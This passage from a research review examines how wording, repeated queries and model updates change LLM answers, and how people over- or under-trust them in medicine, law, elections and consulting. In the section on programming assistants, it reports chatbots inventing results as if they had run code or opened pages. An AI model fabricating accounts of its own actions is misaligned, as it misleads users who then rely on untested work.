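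The disagreement made people more sceptical but didn't help them pick the right answer. Those who had started with a different answer adopted the majority answer 71 per cent of the time when it was right and 69 per cent when it was wrong. These percentages are rough because they come from small groups answering a single question.

Participants who saw conflicting passages also rated the AI's ability slightly lower. With two passages, they understood the text somewhat better, and several said the conflict had made them read more carefully. With three passages, conflict did not significantly improve understanding, and some people simply went by which country came up more often, a poor strategy if a model makes the same mistake in most wordings.

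The researchers then used the responses to simulate AIs of different accuracy. Showing people three passages lowered their opinion of the AI at every level of accuracy, with little sign that the drop was smaller for more accurate AIs. Visible inconsistency could therefore make people undertrust even a very capable model.

A single response can also contradict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions with answers from an invented AI. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the figures it gave, 213 million people out of 430 million, come to about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planned the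 contradictions, which occurred in only three responses, so the difference might have come from those particular questions.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, separated the effect of consistency from that of correctness by writing consistent and contradictory versions of both right and wrong answers. In August 2025, their 604 participants agreed with 85 per cent of the consistent responses and 62 per cent of the contradictory ones.

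The drop in agreement is larger than it looks. The questions had two options and Theta was right half the time, so someone who ignored it would still agree with it half the time on average, whatever they already believed. Consistent responses raised agreement 35 points above that level, while contradictory ones raised it only 12. By this measure, a contradiction removed about two-thirds of Theta's influence. But half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so people who discounted them were also discounting some correct advice.

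Before the questions, some participants watched a short video presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Overall agreement was about the same whichever video they saw, but those who saw the machine video agreed with only 57 per cent of contradictory responses, compared with 87 per cent of consistent ones. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" presentation similarly made people less likely to hand every task to the AI. In both experiments, an impersonal description seems to have made people somewhat more attentive to how the AI performed.

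### What people do in a real conversation

In these experiments, the researchers chose which contradictions people would see, whereas in ordinary use people find a contradiction only if they ask again. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions in June 2024. One participant noticed that ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. Another said of ChatGPT's changing answers to simple questions, "I don't trust it as much."

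Participants usually ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer, in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers then had them repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Participants changed their final answers in only 3 of the 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

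Some participants became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. Repetition rules out one kind of instability, but a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it every time. Asking again can therefore expose an error that depends on wording or chance, but it can also make people more certain of an error the model repeats consistently.

### When only one answer is visible

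Users usually see one answer and no contradiction. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from the text of such an answer whether it is right. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

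Steyvers and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each set of ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 again meaning no better than guessing. Ratings from people who read the models' normal explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. They call this difference the discrimination gap. It shows that the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers.

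Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make them better judges. In a second set of experiments, people scored 0.54 when they read long explanations and 0.57 when they read only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, and the short version had about nine.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This evidence is weaker because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent of the selected questions right and PaLM2 got 50 per cent, so someone who expected the models' usual performance would have seemed overconfident. The poor discrimination scores don't have this problem, since they depend only on whether people rated right answers above wrong ones. Newer models' explanations may differ, so the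 exact scores may no longer hold.

The discrimination gap probably matters for rewording too. When a model's answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, rewording the question could easily change it, yet the answer can read just as smoothly as a much more probable one. Steyvers and colleagues did not test this directly because they didn't reword their questions.

No published experiment appears to have shown people one successful wording and then measured what they expect from a paraphrase. It is therefore an inference that hidden wording effects cause overtrust, but a reasonable one, because people accept most coherent answers and struggle to spot the wrong ones, and Faghih and colleagues found that a right answer to one wording doesn't guarantee a right answer to the next. How much people would overtrust a model depends on the model, since GPT-4.1's right answers stayed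 right after rewording more often than GPT-4o's.

### How unnoticed errors add up

A simple calculation shows why hidden errors tend to produce overtrust, and when they might not. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong, and f the share of right answers that the user mistakes for wrong. A user who keeps an honest tally will overestimate the success rate by

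e(1 − d) − (1 − e)f.

A user overestimates a model's accuracy when they accept more wrong answers than they reject right ones, and underestimates it when the reverse is true. Suppose a user catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of right answers. If the model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the errors they accept make up 10 per cent of all answers and the right answers they reject make up 4 per cent, so they overestimate its accuracy by 6 percentage points. If the model is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, those shares are 2.5 and 4.75 per cent, so they underestimate its accuracy by about 2 points.

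The same user, judging answers in the same way, would overtrust the weaker model and slightly undertrust the stronger one, because a stronger model gives them fewer errors to miss and more right answers to reject by mistake. Real users don't keep a tally of right and wrong answers, and they give visible failures extra weight, which would push them further towards undertrust.

### Does steady performance make people careless?

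Research on aircraft automation suggests that inconsistency can sometimes help people stay alert. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for faults. The system caught a constant share of faults for some people, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at catching faults the system missed, which the researchers call complacency.

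*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail from an early version with 24 people. In each ten-minute block, the system caught 14 of 16 faults at its high level and 9 of 16 at its low level. Participants with the variable system were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with a constant system continued to miss many. Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that when a device behaves the same way each time, people decide early how good it is and stop questioning it.

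Something similar could happen to a person who always words requests in the same way. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people fixing database code, describes one participant who used an LLM "without doubt" for syntax questions after repeated good results. That confidence may be justified for those questions, but it becomes risky if the person rewords a request or moves on to harder ones without checking more carefully.

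The protective effect of variation is less likely to carry over to LLMs, because variation can keep people alert only if they notice it. In the simulator, a fault moved a pointer on a gauge, so anyone who looked could see that the system had missed it. An LLM's reliability may vary just as much from one wording to the next, but it will seem steady to users who can't recognise wrong answers.

Complacency also disappeared in the 1993 experiments when participants only had to watch for faults. The finding therefore applies best to people who supervise an AI while doing other work, such as a programmer running several AI agents at once. It applies less well to someone reading a single answer about their own health.

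If complacency carries over, making a model more consistent could lead people to check it less and miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Users wouldn't necessarily be worse off, because the model would also make fewer errors. The simulator experiments don't show which effect would be larger, because the constant and variable systems were equally reliable on average.

### Deciding whether to ask and whether to believe

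Much of the apparent conflict between findings of overtrust and undertrust arises because the studies look at different decisions. People who already have an AI's answer tend to accept it too readily, as in the experiments with Theta and ChatGPT. When people are deciding whether to use an AI, visible mistakes can make them less willing to, as with the diagram bids and the parenting chatbot Dewey. The same person might avoid AI for a task it would do well, then believe its wrong answer on another task. This pattern doesn't always hold, since a third of the people who worked with Dreyfuss and Raux's "Morgan" chose to give it every problem.

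Users' accounts suggest that bad experiences affect their trust very differently. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about hallucinations they had experienced, which are plausible but false statements by a model. About half (49 per cent) said their trust hadn't changed, 20 per cent reported a minor drop and 31 per cent a significant loss. Only 3 per cent expressed unrestricted trust. One person never trusted ChatGPT on important questions outside their knowledge, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and shopping.

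People can lose trust in an AI without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked an LLM's claims about research papers to the evidence for them. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the LLM than they did with an ordinary interface, but there was no significant change in how much they relied on its answers. A study this small could have missed a modest change. Still, some of the 31 per cent who say they have lost trust in LLMs may be following the models' advice about as often as before.

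## What harm has been found in medicine, law and other work?

The clearest evidence of harm comes from experiments in which people who used AI on invented problems did worse than people who didn't. This happened to management consultants in 2023 and to members of the public judging medical cases in 2024. Other researchers tested models without users and found that typos, tone, language and the form of a question can change advice about health, law and voting. None of these studies tracked what happened to real patients, litigants or voters, so nobody knows how much harm wording causes outside the laboratory.

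### The public and medical advice

The two headache conversations came from an experiment that Bean and colleagues ran between August and October 2024. Its 1,298 participants had to decide what the patient in each case should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and which conditions might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which was usually a search engine or the NHS website.

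The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the full text of each case, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. People without chatbots had 1.76 times the odds of naming one compared with people using them. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3 per cent of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as people without them.

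Most of the loss came after the chatbot had given a useful answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost because of what people told the models or how the models interpreted it. At least another 30 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Conversations typically included about two possible conditions. Only a third of the conditions mentioned were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

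The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with a gallstones case didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's answers.

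Little of the shortfall can be attributed to wording alone, because an incomplete description isn't a paraphrase of a complete one. The study's closest example of a paraphrase is the headache pair, which the researchers call an extreme case. But the study shows how badly a model's test results can mislead its users. For some cases, the models answered more than 80 per cent of related medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using them reached the right answer.

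Participants in the experiment did make poor decisions, but none of them was ill, so the harm was simulated. A person in real pain might describe it more fully or call a doctor.

### Typos, tone and vague complaints

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested wording more directly in *The Medium is the Message* by altering patients' messages while trying to keep the medical content the same. They used questions from cancer patients' records, written by GPT-4, and real health questions from Reddit. They changed or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more dramatic, and added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks or unusual capitals. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med then answered each message.

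The researchers measured how often the advice changed when they repeated an unaltered message, and subtracted that rate to allow for chance. The altered messages changed the advice on whether the patient could manage at home about 7 percentage points more often than repetition alone did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 13 points. The altered messages also raised the rate at which models wrongly told patients to manage at home by about 4 points on average. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because other answers improved.

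A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages for gender and tone, and it may have changed the meaning of some as well as the style. The typos, spaces, exclamation marks and capitals don't have this problem because a simple program inserted them, and they still changed the home-care advice by 5 to 7 points. Llama-3-8B also sorted the answers into categories, so some of the apparent changes in advice may be sorting mistakes.

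*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared LLMs with clinicians, who presumably also react to a patient's tone, and found that LLMs changed their treatment recommendations more when only gender or language style varied. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports the same pattern in 6,232 clinical scenarios. It warns that LLMs could add to doctors' workload, whereas Gourabathina and colleagues found that advice shifted towards less care. It isn't settled whether a change of tone leads models to recommend more care or less, and the answer probably varies between models.

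Wording a question positively or negatively can also change the answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments in both forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Answers to the two forms agreed about the treatment 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for two answers to the same positive question. The framing therefore added about 4 percentage points of disagreement to a baseline of about 24 per cent. The effect grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view over several messages.

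Patients often begin with much less than a full question. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that open with short, misspelled messages. One message, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", comes from a diabetic who has skipped insulin and may have a life-threatening complication. In July 2026, the researchers sent the messages to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three replies to the vomiting message included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines.

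The patient's own guess seems to have steered the models. All three responded to "Leg sore maybe pulled it" with advice about muscle strain, although the case was a possible blood clot. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings. Early advice doesn't always do harm, since patients may get a correction later. When they mentioned a dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, the models corrected it in 8 of 9 conversations. But a tired or reassured patient may stop reading before then. The test had only four cases and ran each once, so it shows that models can give misleading early advice but not how often they do.

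Even these messages came from doctors imitating patients, and most other tests use messages that LLMs have rewritten. Tests on real patients' first messages, with a record of what the patients then did, would be much better evidence.

### Asking a chatbot what the law means

In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US appeals court judge, suggested in a separate opinion that judges might ask LLMs about the ordinary meaning of words. The case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the court decided it on other grounds. Newsom argued that LLMs learn from vast amounts of everyday writing, so they might be useful alongside dictionaries as evidence of how people use a word.

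Newsom returned to the idea that September in *United States v. Deleon*, a case about a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The robber's sentence depended partly on whether the cashier had been "physically restrained". Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. Their answers differed somewhat in length and phrasing but had a common core, and he pointed out that people's answers would vary too.

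In a 2025 paper, *Not Ready for the Bench*, Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models how legal language applied to sets of facts and varied the format of the question. Changing the format could lead the same model to very different conclusions, an effect that repeating the same question would not reveal. The models' answers also matched people's judgements only weakly to moderately, which is a serious problem for a method meant to discover how ordinary people understand words.

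Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) turned real court cases into 500 difficult questions, each with the facts, both sides' arguments and a choice of which side should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes picked different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even on settings meant to remove randomness. These questions were much harder to decide than the meaning of a common phrase, which may explain why Newsom saw more agreement.

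So far, any harm in law is only inferred from these tests. A chatbot's answer didn't decide either of Newsom's cases, and the researchers didn't study judges or clients acting on one. But litigation creates a risk that everyday use doesn't, because each side has a reason to search for the wording that gives the answer it wants. A judge who saw only the prompt a lawyer chose wouldn't know how many others the lawyer had tried.

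### Consultants and programmers

The 2023 paper that named the "jagged technological frontier" reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, all connected with developing a new shoe, consultants using it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than those working without AI, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 per cent better.

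The researchers designed another task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to advise a company about its brands by combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews, which contained clues that GPT-4 tended to miss. About 84 per cent of those working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those using it, some of whom had accepted plausible but wrong advice.

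This is the most direct evidence that uneven competence leads people to worse decisions, because the researchers observed both the AI's failure and the mistakes users made as a result. However, they varied the kind of task rather than the wording, and the client was invented. They also used only one task outside the frontier, which they chose because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the result can't show how often consultants meet such tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and might well solve that task.

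Programmers can also be wrong about what a chatbot is able to do at all. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such mistakes in 11,429 conversations about Python programming. An LLM flagged 754 as possible examples. The researchers read those and found 450 in which the user seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do, such as opening a web page, running code or remembering an earlier session.

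The chatbot openly refused in only a minority of these conversations. Sometimes it answered with a caveat, and sometimes it made up a result as if it had done what the user asked. Among the most common misconceptions, it clearly refused least often where a result was easiest to invent. A programmer who asks the chatbot to test code and gets a convincing account of the test may then use the code without running it.

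The researchers had only the conversations, so they could not tell whether any of the users did so. Some users may also have been testing requests they suspected were impossible. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from a text-only service using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so the same requests would often succeed. But products that look alike still differ in what they can do, so a user who learns what to expect from one can be wrong about another.

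### Election rules and public services

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers their answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria for judging the answers was consistency, which required a chatbot to give materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

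Many answers were accurate, and the chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. More often, they presented outdated information as current or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A user in Scotland could get good answers about rules that are the same across the UK, then trust one about a rule that applies only in England.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, ran a larger test before the American midterm elections. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish, in June 2026. For ordinary questions about how to vote, 71 per cent of English answers were accurate and complete, 12 per cent were outdated or wrong, and most of the rest left out something a voter might need. Two answers from Meta's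 Muse Spark gave the wrong date for the election.

How a question is asked can affect whether the answer explains an exception to a rule. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number and four explained the exception.

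The broader questions weren't paraphrases of the direct one, and a short answer to a general question has to leave something out. But a voter who has never heard of the rule can't ask about it directly, so the models gave their best answer to people who already knew what to ask. Similarly, the medical models did best with cases that doctors had written up in full.

The researchers didn't observe any voters, so lost votes are an inference. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information. De la Fuente and colleagues cite surveys in which only a small share of voters said they knowingly used chatbots for politics. Both can be true, since a small share of American voters can still be millions of people, but neither shows how many people followed a wrong answer.

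### Whose wording gets worse answers?

The best evidence of unequal treatment comes from comparing answers in different languages. In the election test, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 per cent in English to 55 per cent in Spanish, and the share that was outdated or wrong rose from 12 to 18 per cent. Every model did worse in Spanish, but the size of the drop varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 82 per cent, and Muse Spark from 61 to 38 per cent.

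Most of the additional failures in Spanish were omissions. When asked "Can I vote by mail?", the models gave complete answers 77 per cent of the time in English and 42 per cent of the time in Spanish. A Spanish speaker would have trouble noticing the omissions, since the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones and what they included was usually correct. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question only once, so a single pair of answers may differ by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap across 900 answers in each language.

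Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, sending each version of the message 30 times. The model recommended the emergency room in 30 per cent of its answers in English and Arabic but never in Japanese or Hindi, although it rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every language. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate by as much as 76.7 percentage points in languages other than English.

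The model had apparently guessed the patient's country from the language. That might be sensible for a patient in Tokyo, where the health system works differently, but it could mislead a Japanese speaker in Chicago who doesn't mention where they are. Wong tested only one model and one set of symptoms.

Evidence about people who write less fluently in English is more mixed. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to imitate patients with limited English or little experience of computers. Typos changed the advice about managing at home, but raised the rate of wrongly recommending home care by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for dramatic language. Women fared worse than men under most of the changes, and models more often wrongly stopped advising women to see a doctor. The gap also appeared when the researchers removed the patient's gender and grouped patients by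 the gender the model predicted.

Less educated users may be at a disadvantage even if their wording is clear. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT added short descriptions of the user to otherwise identical questions, and found that models were less accurate for users described as having less education or weaker English. Yun and colleagues found no sign that plain language made a model more sensitive to positive or negative framing than technical language did. They also cite a study by Wu and others in which sources fully supported GPT-4's answers to only 30 per cent of the public's medical questions, a lower share than for experts' questions. Those were real questions, but experts and the public ask about different things as well as in different words, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

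These differences could make the harm harder to see. Developers, reviewers and researchers mostly write fluent English and know the technical terms, so a model may work better for them than for the people who depend on it most. Someone who can't easily afford a doctor or a lawyer also has fewer ways to check an answer.

### Do stronger models make these failures rare?

Most of the worst results come from models that were already old when the studies appeared, so stronger models may have solved much of the problem. The strongest support for this view comes from a dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and others found the service understated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and overstated the urgency of 64.8 per cent of cases patients could manage at home. In borderline cases, its advice tended to become less urgent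 when family or friends had played down the symptoms.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 51.6 per cent came from just four cases, each in 16 versions. In the original test, the chatbot also had to choose a letter from A to D and was not allowed to ask questions. The team ran the basic versions of all 60 original cases through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied both the answer format and the wording. The table gives the percentage of answers with an acceptable level of urgency.

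| Wording | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original, clinical | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | 84.4 | 78.7 |

The patient's wording raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when models answered with a letter and lowered it by about 2 when they answered freely. These small, inconsistent effects suggest that good models can handle everyday language if it contains all the facts. The answer format could matter far more. In an earlier test with an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

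The result is only partly reassuring. An LLM wrote the patients' messages under instructions to keep every fact, so they lacked the omissions that caused so much trouble for Bean and colleagues' participants. A doctor still found that 8 of the 60 messages had changed the content or the apparent urgency, and the researchers had to replace them. An average can also stay level while individual answers change in both directions, as happened in Faghih and colleagues' tests. In the four emergency cases, half of the free-text answers recommended same-day care instead of the emergency department.

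The election tests also offer partial support. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers to 89 per cent of the English questions, and all six models usually rejected the false election claims that researchers built into their questions. States United's *AI and Elections* found that chatbots had become more accurate, though they often left out information and sent voters to their state's official website less than half the time. The gap between English and Spanish may be slower to close. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported in 2024 that most models did worse in Spanish but that Gemini's results in the two languages were fairly close. In the 2026 test, which used different questions, a newer Gemini model scored more than 20 points lower in Spanish than in English.

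Users benefit from a stronger model only if they use it. De la Fuente and colleagues tested each company's free default model, and four of the six gave complete and accurate answers to only 61 to 66 per cent of the English questions. The best models of December 2026 are newer than any in these tests and would probably do better.

Rare failures can still affect many people when use is this wide. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned someone's symptoms or condition. If wording led to bad advice in one in a thousand of these personal conversations, about 100 conversations in the sample would have included it. How many people would have been harmed depends on whether they followed the advice, which none of these studies recorded.

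## Do model updates harm users by breaking what they have learned?

A model update can leave users worse off even when it makes the model more accurate, because the new model may fail where users had learned to trust the old one. A 2019 experiment showed this in a simple game. Chatbot updates have since broken prompts and habits that used to work, but nobody appears to have measured how many wrong decisions followed.

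### How a better model can make its user worse off

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 cases correctly. Its user has learned which 20 it gets wrong, and checks and corrects those, so together they get all 100 right. The developer then releases a new model that answers 90 correctly. It gets 16 of the 20 cases that the old model got wrong, but only 74 of the 80 that the old model got right. The user still checks the same 20 cases and corrects the four remaining errors, but accepts the other 80 without checking, including six wrong answers. The user ends up with 94 right answers instead of 100, even though the new model is more accurate.

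Each of the six is a negative flip, a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The compatibility of the update is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right, here 74/80, or 92.5 per cent. It can't be calculated from the two accuracy scores alone. A new model that is right on 90 cases could have lost anywhere from none to ten of the old model's 80 right answers, so its compatibility could be anything from 87.5 to 100 per cent.

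This user is unusually good at checking. If they caught only a share c of the errors among the 20 cases they check, they would get 80 + 20c cases right with the old model and 90 + 4c with the new one, so the update would harm them only if c were above 62.5 per cent. Someone who never checks anything goes from 80 right answers to 90. An incompatible update therefore does the most harm to the people who had learned the old model best.

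After the update, the user also keeps checking 16 cases that no longer need it, and nothing prompts them to stop.

### The assembly line after an update

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this mechanism in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), using the assembly-line game in which workers learned when to trust an AI called Marvin. Their shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes the set-up. Each worker played 150 rounds. For the first 75, Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time and wrong on objects with a particular pair of features, such as blue squares. The researchers then replaced it with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time.

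For one group of workers, the rule behind Marvin's errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which narrowed the rule, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. A worker who kept following the old rule would check some objects needlessly but would never accept a new error. The third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin wrong about some objects it used to get right.

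Compatible updates raised workers' scores, but workers who got the incompatible update scored lower than those whose AI, Marvin, never improved. Performance dropped after the update, then settled as people learned the new rule.

The payments help explain why. A worker who knew the old rule perfectly would earn an average of 320 cents per 100 rounds, and one who knew the new rule perfectly would earn 340. But each time a worker accepted a new error, they missed a gain of 4 cents and paid a penalty of 16. One such error therefore cancelled the 20 cents a worker could gain over 100 rounds with the better Marvin. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work. The same update would do less damage where the penalty for a wrong answer is little more than the reward for a right one.

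The damage in the game was temporary, but a temporary loss can matter a great deal in a hospital. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume the second is right just because it comes from the newer version. Hatherley also describes two hospitals that each update their own copy of a system with data from their own patients. A doctor who works at both would have to learn two sets of errors for what looks like the same product.

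### How often do new models lose old successes?

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible updates are when nobody tries to make them compatible. They used records from three fields where programs help people predict whether a convict will reoffend, a borrower will default, or a patient will die in hospital. They trained an old version of each program on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, repeated this 500 times, and averaged the results, again using AUC to measure how well each program ranks cases.

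| Type of program | Task | AUC, old | AUC, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

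Every new version ranked cases better than the old one, but got wrong between 24 and 60 per cent of the cases the old one had got right. These losses are probably larger than in most real updates. A program trained on only 200 examples gets many answers right by luck, which doesn't carry over to the next version. Compatibility also depends on the cutoff between yes and no, which doesn't affect AUC, so a change in the cutoff could flip many answers even as the ranking improves. Still, the results show that ordinary training does nothing special to preserve old successes.

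Every negative flip is an error by the new model, so flips should become rarer as models improve. But they can still be concentrated where they do the most harm. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to rely on a system for older patients. An update raises the system's accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent but adds errors on those patients. At 98 per cent accuracy, negative flips can affect at most two patients in 100. If 20 of those 100 are older and both flips fall among them, the system now fails on a tenth of the patients for whom the doctor trusts it most.

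### Would users notice a new model?

A user who gets a bad answer to a familiar question can't easily tell whether the cause is the wording, chance or a new model. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested whether people can tell when the model has changed. Their 252 participants each made eight face recognition searches for matches to seven portraits from the American Civil War, one of which came up twice. Each search used a Microsoft model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random. After every search but the first, participants said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous search.

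Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9 per cent of the time, about as often as chance. They reported a change after 57 per cent of the real changes, but also after 62 per cent of the searches in which the model had stayed the same. They could have told the two models apart by the number of possible matches, which averaged 378 for the older model and 20 for the newer one. They could see these numbers, but relied mainly on how accurate each search had seemed. Nearly every search used a new portrait, so an easy portrait could make it seem that the model had improved.

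As a group, though, participants did rate the new model as more accurate. Without knowing which model was which, they gave the new one an average of 34 and the old one 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings from many people can therefore reveal a change that individuals can't reliably detect, so developers would be wrong to dismiss many complaints just because each one is weak evidence.

The new model also helped people who didn't know they were using it. Participants found 63 per cent of the true matches among its results, compared with 56 per cent among the old model's, and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. Mohanty and colleagues consider this a minimal gain from a much better model, but their percentages leave out matches that the model never retrieved. In their own tests, the new model retrieved 76 per cent of the true matches and the old one 54 per cent. Multiplying the two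 rates for each model suggests that people found about 48 per cent of all matches with the new model and 30 per cent with the old. These estimates are rough because the averages don't cover exactly the same searches.

Participants had little time to learn how the old model behaved, so the experiment doesn't test whether a silent update breaks what users have learned over a long time. But it casts doubt on whether users would quickly notice such an update and start checking more carefully. Even participants who believed the model had changed behaved almost as before. They scrolled through about two more results, but didn't compare more photographs or take longer.

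### When users know about the update

People who know about an update may still misjudge it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had 361 people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous with help from an AI that showed the two features behind each prediction. Halfway through, the researchers announced an update. All participants then got the same predictions, but for some the AI showed different features than before.

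Participants noticed when the explanations changed, but they followed the AI's advice about as often as before. In a second experiment, on whether borrowers would repay their loans, people had their own ideas about which features matter. Their stated trust varied with how well the new explanations fitted those ideas, but there was again no reliable change in how often they took the advice.

In a path analysis of the 98 people who had best understood the old mushroom model, the more change people perceived in the explanations, the more accurate they thought the AI had become. They had no good reason to think so, because the researchers had given them no feedback about accuracy. People may expect an update to be an improvement, which is risky if the AI has just become less reliable on the cases where they trusted it.

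### ChatGPT in 2023

In the best-known study of a changing chatbot, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

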